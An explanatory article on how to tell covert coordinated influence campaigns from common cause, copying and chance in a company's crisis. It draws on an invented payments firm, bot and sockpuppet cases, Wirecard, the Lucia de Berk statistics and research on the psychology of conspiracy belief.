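# How to Tell Covert Coordinated Influence from Coincidence in an Organization's Crisis

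## The explanations to be told apart

Covert coordinated influence is an attempt to sway an organization's decisions through people or online accounts that secretly follow a shared plan. People suspect it most in a crisis, when resignations, hostile articles, lawsuits and angry posts tend to arrive together. Platform security teams, competition authorities, intelligence analysts and corporate investigators all have methods for investigating such suspicions, and psychologists have studied why people sometimes see coordination where there is none and sometimes miss it.

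Aldermere is an invented company that sells payment software and is listed on a stock exchange. On a Monday, one of its directors resigns without giving a reason. On Thursday, a newspaper publishes a critical article about the company's bookkeeping. Early the next week, a short seller, an investor who profits if the share price falls, publishes a hostile report, and a second director leaves. By Wednesday, the tenth day, several hundred social media accounts, nearly all of them new, are demanding that the chief executive go. The chief executive tells the board that someone is orchestrating all of it.

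That may be true. But at least five explanations fit the same ten days:

- Covert coordination: a rival, or the short seller, has won over the two directors, briefed the reporter and bought the accounts, and everyone involved keeps quiet about the arrangement.
- Open coordination: a group of shareholders wants new management, has published a letter to that effect, and asks its supporters to post.
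- Common cause: the books are wrong. The directors saw it in the board papers, the reporter heard it from a former employee, and the short seller worked it out from the company's filings.
- Copying: the reporter notices the first resignation, the short seller rushes out a half-finished report because of the article, and users repeat a slogan they have seen other users repeat. Each reacts to the one before, and nobody has arranged anything.
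- Chance convergence: one director is ill, the other has a better offer, the article and the report had each been months in the making, and the dates happened to fall together.

Observers tend to underrate common cause, because the shared trigger is often out of sight. Director resignations are a good example. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, found that after an independent director leaves by surprise, a company is more likely to restate its earnings, face a shareholder lawsuit and suffer an extreme fall in its share price. That pattern alone would also fit a story in which the resignation does the damage. So they compared resignations with deaths. A death takes a director off the board too, but not because the director saw trouble coming. As Gocek (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, summarizes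 the result, directors leave because they anticipate bad events, and their leaving does not bring the events about. At Aldermere, then, a resignation followed by bad headlines is a fairly ordinary sequence that needs no plotter. (A plotter could still exploit it.)

Common cause is also easy to confuse with chance. In one week of November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the US aviation regulator and others all had computer outages. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if these were unconnected. *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (Waldvogel, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" of a connection. Their disagreement was partly about the word "connected",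 which can mean that someone planned the failures or only that they share a source. Experts quoted in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed to a shared source: AI tools had been finding software flaws much faster than before, and companies were rushing out repairs, which can themselves cause failures. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Rubio also mentioned the repairs. They need not account for every outage, and some may have been coincidence. Sabin notes that the week had the highest count in twelve months but was far from unprecedented over a longer span.

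The same week also shows that several explanations can be true at once. Nobody is known to have planned the outages, but suspected bots (automated accounts) circulated identical posts linking Microsoft's failure to a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia and to bank outages in Japan and Paraguay. Nobody has established who ran the accounts. The posts may well have been covertly coordinated even if the outages were not.

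Mixtures of this sort are common in corporate controversies. When the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in 2025, the monitoring firm PeakMetrics flagged 44.5% of 52,000 early posts as likely bot activity. But the firm said that meme and activist accounts had started the boycott call and bots had then amplified it, according to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel outrage was almost certainly driven by bots, researchers say*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* reports Facebook's finding that deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and that real people also unwittingly share the campaigns' material.

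Aldermere's board should therefore ask which explanation fits each event. The books may be wrong, the directors may have left for that reason, the short seller may have been copying the newspaper, and someone with no link to any of them may have bought the several hundred accounts. The chief executive would then be right that the accounts were coordinated, but wrong that coordination explains the rest of the crisis.

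### What makes influence covert and coordinated

The definition at the start has three parts: a shared plan, concealment of the plan, and an aim to move the organization's decisions. Philosophers define conspiracy in much the same way. Dentith and Orr, in *Secrecy and Conspiracy*, start from "a secretive plot between two or more people toward some end", though they go on to ask how essential secrecy is to the idea. Dentith (2018), in *A (naive) view of conspiracy as collective action*, says only that conspirators work together "typically in secret". Secrecy matters more for an organization in crisis than in the general theory, because a board can weigh an open demand on its merits and knows whom to answer. Aldermere's chief executive holds a conspiracy belief, which is a belief that a group is secretly acting together toward a harmful end. The term leaves open whether the belief is true.

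Without a shared plan, people are acting separately, though some may be hiding their identities. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the example of an ill-intentioned user with a single fake account, who deceives but coordinates with nobody. If the same user runs three hundred accounts, that counts as coordination because one actor is posing as a crowd.

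Coordination without concealment is ordinary politics and commerce. In January 2021 small investors organized on Reddit, in a forum anyone could read, to drive up the price of GameStop shares, and inflicted heavy losses on hedge funds that had bet against the company. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, class this as coordination without a central authority. Open coordination can also be very tight. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, found that media organizations, activists and advertising networks coordinate "to very high degrees", so a high degree of coordination alone is weak evidence of secrecy.

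It isn't always clear whether an operation counts as concealed. Some participants in the Arab Spring hid their names from the police while calling openly for joint action, so they concealed their identities but not their plan. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organized a mass reservation of tickets they didn't intend to use for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, and left the hall embarrassingly empty. They organized in public view but still fooled the rally's organizers. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the teenagers, because they used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users. That answer follows from the company's own rule, since *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, requires that fake accounts be central to the operation.

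Such a rule works for a platform but is too narrow for a board. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from the watchdog group The Midas Project, found that a marketing company had likely paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. The influencers were real people with real followings. One post was labeled as an advertisement, which made it open advertising, but most carried no sign of payment and so were part of something covert. A similar distinction applies to short sellers. A short seller who states the bet on the front of the report is not hiding a motive, and Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* describes how the firm Muddy Waters now tells readers that it may close out "possibly all" of its position once a report is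 public.

Covert coordinated activity that isn't meant to influence decisions is fraud, spam or mischief that happens to use the organization's name. A PeakMetrics spokesperson told Sabin that most of the bot activity around the November outages was meant to game the platforms' algorithms. The accounts posting angrily at Aldermere could be of this kind. Their operator may want to attract attention and sell it, and not care who runs the company. Intent is the hardest part to establish because an observer has to infer it from actions.

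An influence operation, in the usual sense, is an organized effort to sway opinion or decisions that hides who is behind it.

### Four separate questions

People who say "someone is orchestrating this" are claiming that there was coordination, that it was large, that a particular party directed it, and that it changed what happened. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence. In Nvidia's leadership crisis of November 2026, they have different answers.

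Early that month, the Financial Times published allegations about the private life of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that raised national security concerns. Dozens of accounts defended him, and six of them made the same point about Nvidia's chips and China in nearly the same words. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* places them in a network of over 400 apparent sockpuppets (invented personas with a hidden operator). The evidence that the accounts were coordinated is strong.

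The network had posted thousands of times on Nvidia's side since November 2025, but the number of posts is a poor measure of its size because an account can post without an audience. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, 200 of them had posted against AI. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports a Clemson University researcher's finding that most of the bots X blamed for public opposition to data centers had drawn no engagement.

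Attribution means establishing who directed an action. Model Republic traces the pro-Nvidia network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. Nvidia says it has tried and failed to identify the source. Even identifying the operator with confidence would not establish who the client was, because the same accounts appear to have been used for several clients, and the party a campaign favors is not always the one that ordered it.

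Huang resigned despite his defenders, and on November 23 the board voted unanimously to bring him back, as the accounts had wanted. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that the board acted after discussions with Huang and input from senior government officials, and a day after President Trump had publicly called for his return. With such strong causes already known, the fact that the campaign got what it wanted is hardly evidence that the posts had any effect.

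At Aldermere, an investigator who proves that one person ran all the new accounts has answered the first question only for those accounts. The investigator still doesn't know who that person works for or whether any director read any of the posts.

### Four terms

A base rate is how often the suspected thing happens in comparable cases, before considering the evidence in this one. For Aldermere, it would be the share of similar corporate crises that turn out to involve a covert campaign. Meta reports more than 200 takedowns since 2017 of covert influence operations and other abusive networks. This proves that covert campaigns exist but doesn't give a base rate, because nobody has counted the crises without one. A comparison can also make a number less alarming. Sabin reports that suspected bots wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts about an outage at the software company Workday, but also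 27% of the other posts.

A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue is if there was covert coordination than if there was not. Angry posts after a scandal are likely either way, so they are weak evidence. Payments from one source to both departing directors would be strong evidence. Bayes' rule then combines the clues with the base rate.

A null model describes statistically what the data would look like if nobody were coordinating. A fair null model for Aldermere has to allow for thousands of people reading the same article on the same morning and reacting within hours. Researchers who apply statistical tests to accounts have not settled how to build one. Mannocci and colleagues write that their field still lacks well-defined null models and that many detection methods rely on rules of thumb specific to one platform or task.

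A false positive is a person, account or event wrongly flagged as part of a coordinated effort. A similar mistake occurred in October 2026, when Meta's automated defenses took down the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement. An AI tool had been reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts, which looked like bot traffic. Torff (2026), in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*, reports that organizers lost access for more than an hour and that Meta apologized.

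### Two errors and who pays for them

An observer can wrongly accuse people of conspiring or miss a real conspiracy. Guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely, so it matters whom each one harms. In the case of the German payments company Wirecard, the authorities accused the wrong people and missed the real deception.

In early 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard, and the shares plunged. BaFin, the German financial regulator, suspected a plot between journalists and short sellers. It banned short selling of the shares for two months and in April filed criminal complaints against short sellers and two of the newspaper's reporters. Almost two months before the complaints, a surveillance unit at the Frankfurt exchange had examined more than half of the trading volume and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, though BaFin had access to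 further trading data, according to *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (Bloomberg News, 2021). In June 2020 Wirecard collapsed after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. The Daily Herald reported that Munich prosecutors then closed the case against the reporters, calling their reporting "fundamentally accurate" and saying they had found no evidence of concrete contacts with short sellers. BaFin's president later told the Financial Times in an interview that, "broadly speaking", the newspaper had been right and BaFin had been wrong (Storbeck and Müller, *German watchdog says Wirecard mistakes have made it more willing*, 2025).

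The false accusation first harmed the accused. The two reporters spent more than a year under criminal investigation. Fraser Perring, a short seller who says he sent BaFin his findings in February 2016, heard nothing until he learned in 2018 that he was under criminal inquiry. Focus Malaysia's *Germany’s long, lonely campaign* reports that prosecutors eventually dropped the case. The accusation also discredited a correct warning, and anyone who bought Wirecard shares because of the regulator's apparent confidence lost money.

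The reporters also told the Committee to Protect Journalists that Wirecard had targeted them for years with hacking, physical surveillance, attempted bribes and online abuse. If so, the regulator was right to suspect covert action around Wirecard, but it suspected the wrong side and overlooked the company's own campaign.

At Aldermere, a false accusation would harm the two former directors and the reporter, and later the shareholders, because the board would be looking for plotters instead of checking its books. If the board missed a real plot, the chief executive would lose the job, and staff and shareholders might be left with a leadership that someone else had chosen for them. The chief executive stands to gain from the accusation whether or not it is true, because it shifts the board's attention from the books to the critics.

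## How often unrelated events cluster

Aldermere had five setbacks in ten days, and its chief executive thinks that is too many to be a coincidence. To check, the board needs to know how many setbacks the company has in an ordinary year, and how many other combinations of setbacks would have looked just as suspicious. Both numbers are usually larger than people assume.

### The arithmetic of coincidence

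The standard illustration is the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two of them share a birthday. Most people expect the group to have to be much larger, probably because they imagine someone matching their own birthday. But any two people will do, and 23 people form 253 pairs. (Three hundred social media accounts form 44,850 pairs, so some will look alike by accident.)

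Setbacks work the same way. Suppose a company has ten unrelated setbacks a year, each equally likely to fall in any of the 52 weeks. The second falls in a different week from the first with probability 51/52, the third falls outside both earlier weeks with probability 50/52, and so on down to 43/52 for the tenth. The product of these fractions, about 0.40, is the probability that all ten fall in different weeks. At least two setbacks therefore share a week by chance in about 60% of years. Three or more share a week in only about 4% of years.

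These figures rise quickly when the rules loosen. If setbacks in neighboring weeks also count as a match, the 60% becomes 95%. If the company has twenty setbacks a year instead of ten, the chance of a week with at least three rises from 4% to 30%. It is easy to get from ten to twenty because nobody has defined a setback. A lost customer could count, or a rude question at the annual meeting. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller wrote in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989) that "changing the conditions for coincidence slightly can change the numbers a lot." *birthday surprises* (2005) reproduces the passage along with an example in which 14 people are enough for even odds that two have birthdays on the same day or on consecutive days.

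Diaconis and Mosteller also described the law of truly large numbers: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, quotes their main example, a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. A newspaper put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is correct for one named person who buys a single ticket in each of two lotteries. But the newspaper would have run the story whoever had won twice, and millions of Americans buy tickets, often many at a time. Two statisticians at Purdue University calculated that someone in the United States was more likely than not to win twice within seven years.

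Officials can make the same mistake. When the Bulgarian lottery drew the same numbers twice in a row in 2009, the sports minister ordered an investigation. Scientific American's *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* attributes the repeat to chance, given the number of lotteries and how often they hold draws. The minister was still right to investigate, since a rigged draw would have looked the same from outside.

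A cluster that is unlikely on any particular day can be very likely to occur on at least one day in a year. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, imagine 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more of them is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is over 93%. People who notice such a day have seen a real cluster. *The quantitative measure and statistical distribution of fame* (2018) similarly concludes that the clusters people see in celebrity deaths are partly real, and that they follow from the large number of famous people who die each year.

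If a company like Aldermere has ten setbacks a year at random, the chance that five of them fall within ten days of each other is roughly 1 in 2,000. Among 5,000 such listed companies, two or three would have a cluster like this every year, and Aldermere could be one of them. But coincidence is still a poor explanation for all five events, and the board should look for a better one. A plot is only one possibility. The calculation assumes that the five events were independent, and they probably weren't. If some of them were reactions to others, there are fewer separate events to explain.

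### Choosing the pattern after seeing the data

Aldermere's chief executive chose which five events to group together, and over what period, after they had happened. If a lawsuit had arrived instead of the second resignation, it would have been on the list, and if the events had taken three weeks, the suspicious period would have been three weeks. A probability calculated for exactly these five events in these ten days leaves out the other patterns that would have prompted the same accusation.

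In *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) explain the difficulty with another lottery. John Smith, who lives in the Da Costastraat in Leiden, wins the jackpot. His chance of winning was tiny, the chance that someone in his street would win was a little larger, and the chance that someone in Leiden would win was larger again. None of these is the correct probability of "what happened", because nobody had any reason to single out John Smith, his street or his city until he won.

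To correct for this, Aldermere's board could decide before looking at the records which events count (such as director resignations, lawsuits, critical articles in national newspapers and short sellers' reports), how long the window is and how many events make a cluster. It would then apply those rules to data that did not prompt the suspicion, such as the company's previous five years, the same years at similar companies, or the months still to come. If clusters of that size turn up regularly in the older records, the recent one is less remarkable than it seemed.

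The events of those ten days are still a good reason to investigate, but they can't also serve as a statistical test of the suspicion they raised. Other evidence from the same ten days, such as a payment or a message between two of the people involved, can still be used to test it because that evidence didn't give rise to the suspicion.

### The case of Lucia de Berk

A Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison after hearing a probability calculation that broke most of these rules. She worked at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague, where colleagues had gossiped for months about her hard childhood and striking personality. In September 2001 a child in her care died suddenly. The hospital declared the death unexpected, and its officials searched the records for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations on her shifts. Investigators then did the same for the Red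 Cross Hospital, where she had worked earlier. Police arrested her that December.

The prosecution asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, whether chance could explain her presence at so many "incidents". He used these figures, which Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, reproduce:

| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents on her shifts |
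|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |

In Elffers's null model, the incidents fell on shifts at random, at most one per shift. At the children's hospital, the chance that all eight would fall on de Berk's shifts was 142/1029 × 141/1028 × … × 135/1022, or about 1 in 9 million. Elffers knew that these same incidents had led him to examine her, so he multiplied the result by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, to get about 1 in 335,000. On ward 41, the chance that her single shift would include one of the five incidents was 5 in 366, or about 1 in 73. On ward 42, the chance that at least five of the fourteen incidents would fall on her shifts was about 1 in 14. Elffers multiplied the three results together and told the court that the probability was less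 than 1 in 342 million.

The last multiplication was a mistake. Each of the three results is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance is at work, and the product of several p-values is not itself a p-value. Meester and colleagues imagine a nurse who has worked on 100 wards and had an ordinary number of incidents on each, so that her p-value is about one half every time. Multiplying these p-values gives less than one in a million million million million, so a nurse looks guiltier the more wards she has worked on. Gill and colleagues combined the three wards and calculated that a nurse with 201 of the 1,734 shifts would be present for at least 14 of the 27 incidents by chance 1 time in 3.8 million. That is about a hundred times more likely than the figure the court had heard, though still tiny.

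Multiplying by 27 did not solve the problem of selection either. Elffers could equally well have multiplied by the number of nurses in the hospital or in the country, and the data give no basis for choosing among these. Meester and colleagues preferred to leave out the children's hospital, because its records had raised the suspicion, and to test only the two Red Cross wards. After accounting for two more of her shifts that had since come to light, they got a probability of 0.022, or about 1 in 45. They called this independent but rather weak confirmation that more incidents happened on her shifts than on other nurses'.

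The null model also left out differences between shifts and between nurses. More patients die at some hours than at others, and nurses do not draw their shifts at random. An event becomes an "incident" when a nurse calls a doctor, and some nurses call more readily than others. Gill and colleagues let each nurse have a personal rate of incidents, drawn from an exponential distribution, so that many nurses have low rates, a few have high ones, and one nurse's rate is often double another's. Nurses would average 3.13 incidents in 201 shifts, and the chance of a nurse having 14 or more would be (3.13/4.13)^14, which is 0.021, or 1 in 49.

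This is the corrected figure that people usually cite, and it uses the same table that gave 1 in 342 million. It isn't necessarily the true probability, because Gill and colleagues assumed the spread between nurses rather than measuring it, and they knew of no research on how large it is. An early version of their paper used a revised set of incidents and gave 1 in 9. In its report, the Royal Statistical Society says the chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. The calculation does show that the 1 in 342 million figure depended on treating nurses as interchangeable, an assumption nobody had checked.

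The table of incidents was also open to error, because the people who compiled it knew that de Berk was the suspect, had no fixed definition of an incident and relied partly on memory. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2022) reports that one incident first attributed to de Berk turned out to have happened while she was on vacation, and that someone then reclassified it as not an incident. Small errors like this can greatly change the calculated probability. The table for the children's hospital shows no incidents in the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work. If the compilers had missed four, the probability for that ward would rise from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 30,000, and if they had missed eight, to 1 in 1,889.

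Elffers told the court that a small probability did not prove that de Berk was a murderer. She might have been a poor nurse, he wrote, or have had harder shifts, or someone might have set her up. The judges in 2003 nevertheless took his figures to mean that coincidence was extremely improbable. That comes close to confusing the probability of so many incidents if she was innocent with the probability that she was innocent given so many incidents. The second probability also depends on how rare murderous nurses are.

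In 2004 the appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders, and said that no statistical calculation had played a part in its verdict. But it regarded only one or two of the killings as proved by medical evidence. It counted the rest as proved because it thought so many incidents on one nurse's shifts could hardly be chance, so the verdict still relied on a judgment of improbability.

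De Berk owed her retrial largely to Metta de Noo, a doctor related by marriage to the hospital's chief pediatrician, and de Noo's brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, who publicly criticized the court's reasoning. The decisive point was that the toxicological evidence for the central death was unsound. She left prison in 2008 to await the outcome, and in 2010 a court acquitted her of all charges. The judges praised the nurses' efforts to save their patients and said that medical errors had shortened some of the patients' lives. Independent experts also identified a possible common cause. The rise in deaths on her ward coincided with a management decision to move babies with genetic birth defects there from intensive care. At about the same time de Berk, whom the hospital had rated an excellent nurse, was qualifying for more difficult work.

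### What statisticians recommend for hospitals

The Royal Statistical Society published its report partly because of this case. Its seven recommendations start from the premise that a cluster of deaths does not prove a crime, however small the p-value. The report says all parties should consult professional statisticians. Expert witnesses should say how large an effect is as well as how improbable, and explain what a p-value does and does not mean. Investigators should identify and measure other possible causes before blaming anyone. A panel independent of both the suspect and the hospital should guide them, because administrators may more readily accept that a nurse was at fault than that they made a bad decision themselves. Pathologists and other specialists who judge whether a death was suspicious should not know who was on duty. If an investigation has already gone wrong, the court should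 hear from independent statisticians.

Green and colleagues take clusters seriously. Other doctors first became concerned about Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, because so many of his patients were dying. Police investigated in 1998 but found too little evidence to charge him. They later discovered that someone had altered patients' wills in his favor, and that he had given lethal doses of sedatives to healthy people and falsified their records. In 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders. The cluster was a correct warning, but the case against him rested on the wills and records. Green and colleagues add that when a careful search finds no such evidence where one would expect it, that counts in the suspect's favor.

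The report leaves open whether its advice applies outside hospitals, but much of it would apply to a company. At Aldermere, the chief executive's staff would probably compile the list of hostile events, and they would have reason to include borderline cases from the ten days and overlook similar ones from last year. An outsider could instead classify a few years of articles and resignations with the dates removed.

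Statisticians have also raised concerns about the case of Lucy Letby, an English nurse. Juries convicted her in 2023 and 2024 of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital. The prosecution showed the jury a chart of 25 suspicious events, and Letby was the only nurse present at all of them. Critics object that the chart left out deaths and collapses not classed as suspicious. In 2025 an international panel of doctors said it had found no medical evidence of murder. Defenders of the convictions reply that the prosecution never relied on a probability and presented medical evidence about each child, blood tests that it said pointed to insulin poisoning, and Letby's own notes. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* acknowledges members' concerns, says that well-run monitoring of hospital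 data can help detect murders early, and takes no side on the verdicts. The Court of Appeal refused Letby permission to appeal in 2024. In February 2025 her lawyers applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to that court.

### One fault that looked like many thefts

Some clusters are far too large for chance and still involve no wrongdoing by the people under suspicion. Green and colleagues mention a run of baby deaths in Toronto that investigators first linked to a nurse, but new latex parts in feeding tubes and bottles may have been responsible. On a neonatal ward in England, a statistician worked out the date when deaths had begun to rise, and a doctor recognized it as the date when the hospital had changed its milk formula supplier.

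The British Post Office made this mistake on a national scale. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran many of those branches began to see cash shortfalls in the system. Their contracts made them liable for losses, and many paid the difference themselves. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting and prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court in London found that the software had contained bugs that could create such shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute.

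Each case had a plausible explanation on its own, since some people who handle cash do steal. Many subpostmasters recall calling the helpline and hearing that nobody else had the problem. That made each shortfall look like one person's dishonesty and hid the best evidence for a common cause, the number of similar cases. It would have been an extraordinary coincidence for hundreds of people with no record of dishonesty to decide separately to steal, all after the same software arrived. The Post Office could have compared the rate of shortfalls before and after installation, as the statistician did with the deaths on the English ward. But it had bought the system and was defending it, so it was badly placed to look for the fault.

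The Post Office treated one problem as hundreds of separate thefts. Finding out when the trouble began and what else changed at that time would have helped there, and it would also help Aldermere's chief executive, who has attributed five events to one plot. If both directors left soon after the board received a particular set of accounts, those accounts are the first thing to examine.

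## Why people see plots where there are none, and miss real ones

After ten bad days, it seemed obvious to Aldermere's chief executive, without any calculation, that someone was behind the company's troubles. Psychologists trying to explain why a plot can seem obvious have pointed to a loss of control, a habit of reading intention into accidents, a feeling that big events need big causes, and mistakes about probability.

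Most of the evidence linking traits to conspiracy beliefs is correlational. Researchers measure a trait and a belief in the same people at about the same time, so they can't tell whether one caused the other or something else caused both. They usually report a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two things have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two have in common. Even r = 0.4, a fairly strong result in this field, leaves 84% of the variation in belief unexplained.

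### Loss of control

Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, proposed that people who cannot control events try to regain a sense of control by finding patterns, including ones that aren't there. In one of their six experiments, 25 people recalled a threatening situation that they either had or had not controlled. They then looked at random dots and read ambiguous stories about possible plots. Those who recalled lacking control saw about three images in the dots, compared with one for the others, and rated a conspiracy as more likely (4.42 compared with 3.50). The difference in conspiracy ratings was nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

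Another experiment used a setting more like Aldermere's. Participants read that the stock market was either volatile or stable, then saw the same 24 statements about two companies. Company A had 16 positive statements and 8 negative ones, and company B had 8 positive and 4 negative, so the proportions were identical. People who had read about a volatile market remembered an average of five negative statements about company B, and 25% chose to invest in it. People who had read about a stable market remembered about four, and 58% chose to invest in company B.

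Each experiment had only about 25 to 50 participants. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged this but argued that the consistent results made up for it. That defense is weaker than it sounds, because an experiment with 25 people would miss an effect of nine-tenths of a standard deviation almost half the time. Nearly all of the six experiments succeeded, which is more than we should expect.

Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments and found no effect on conspiracy belief, magical thinking or any other measure. They also reanalyzed the earlier literature and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that experiments that found an effect were published more often than those that didn't. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does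 Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, used Whitson and Galinsky's instructions with about 300 people. Recalling a lack of control did make participants feel less in control, but their conspiracy beliefs were slightly lower than everyone else's, a difference small enough to be chance. None of their six studies found a causal effect. When Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled published and unpublished studies, the average effect was close to zero.

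The correlational evidence linking low personal control to conspiracy belief has held up better than the experimental evidence. In the first two studies by Stojanov and colleagues, people who generally felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in conspiracies, with correlations a little above 0.2 in size. But the largest review found a smaller correlation. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants and found r = 0.04 for low personal control, which was not distinguishable from zero in its main analysis. Feeling powerless in society and seeing the world as dangerous were much more strongly linked to conspiracy belief.

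A real crisis could still have an effect. Writing a few lines about an old memory is very different from watching directors leave and the share price fall. Nobody has good experimental evidence either way about executives in that position, so attributing the chief executive's theory to stress is a guess.

### Patterns in noise

Some people may see more patterns than others whatever their circumstances. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, showed 264 Americans ten random sequences of coin tosses and asked how random each one looked. Participants who thought the tosses followed a pattern also tended to believe more in well-known conspiracy theories (r = 0.37) and in theories the researchers had supplied about the drink Red Bull (r = 0.44).

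The researchers then tried to induce belief in conspiracy theories by telling some of 223 new participants to look for patterns in the tosses. They told the rest that the sequences were random. The first group saw more patterns but believed no more conspiracy theories than the second. In the third study, of 214 people, seeing patterns in Jackson Pollock's drip paintings correlated with belief in existing conspiracy theories (r = 0.36), but seeing them in Victor Vasarely's geometric paintings, where nearly everyone does, did not. So belief in conspiracy theories seems to be linked to seeing patterns that most people don't see, not to being good at finding patterns.

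Later results are mixed. *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise* (Hartmann and Müller, 2023) found that people who reported seeing objects in pure noise endorsed more conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Their further study of 723 people, *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception through signal detection*, found a clear link between seeing such illusory patterns and paranormal belief, but the link with conspiracy belief was not statistically significant overall.

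### Intentions, big causes and good stories

When a director resigns without giving a reason, observers have to guess at one. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) tested whether people who tend to read actions as deliberate also tend to believe in conspiracies. Students read twelve sentences such as "She kicked the dog," described what they pictured, and then said whether it had happened on purpose or by accident. The 86 students in the analysis chose "on purpose" for an average of about seven and a half of the twelve. Those who chose it more often tended to believe slightly more in conspiracies (r = 0.22, about 5% of the variation). In a separate sample of 83, students who were more inclined to attribute feelings and intentions to animals and objects also scored higher on conspiracy belief (r = 0.39). Both results are correlational, and a 2024 review, *The Ant and the Grasshopper*,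 notes that not all studies find a link between seeing actions as intentional and believing in conspiracies.

The idea that people expect a big event to have a big cause has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. In *A major event has a major cause*, Leman and Cinnirella (2007) gave each of 64 people one of four versions of a story about an attack on a president. Readers thought a conspiracy more likely when the president died than when he survived, although the attacker's actions were much the same. This was a true experiment, but only about 16 people read each version. *Conspiracy theories*, Natasha Dore's account of research she assisted, describes two newer experiments by the psychologist Andy Vonasch. Participants were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy behind an invented disaster when its official cause was small, and did not believe that so small a cause could have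 produced it. If the same happens at Aldermere, an honest explanation such as "one director was ill" will sound like a cover story, because an illness will seem too small to have caused the crisis.

Adding a motive can also make a story more convincing while making it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former student activist, to people, and many rated "Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and between 50% and 90% of people make it, depending on the version of the problem.

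*Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy* (Brotherton and French, 2014) used versions of the conjunction problem that hint at a conspiracy. In one, Patrick, who tests drugs for a pharmaceutical company, discovers that one of them raises the risk of heart disease. Participants estimated the chance that a computer failure destroyed his data, the chance that he was taken off the project, and the chance of both. "Both" suggests a cover-up, so it can feel likelier than either event alone, though it can't be. In samples of 91 members of the public and 95 students, stronger believers in conspiracy theories made more of these errors, including on stories with no conspiracy in them. *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction fallacy* (PsyPost, 2021) reports that a later study of coronavirus theories also found the association,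 but could not establish whether the errors lead to the belief or the belief to the errors.

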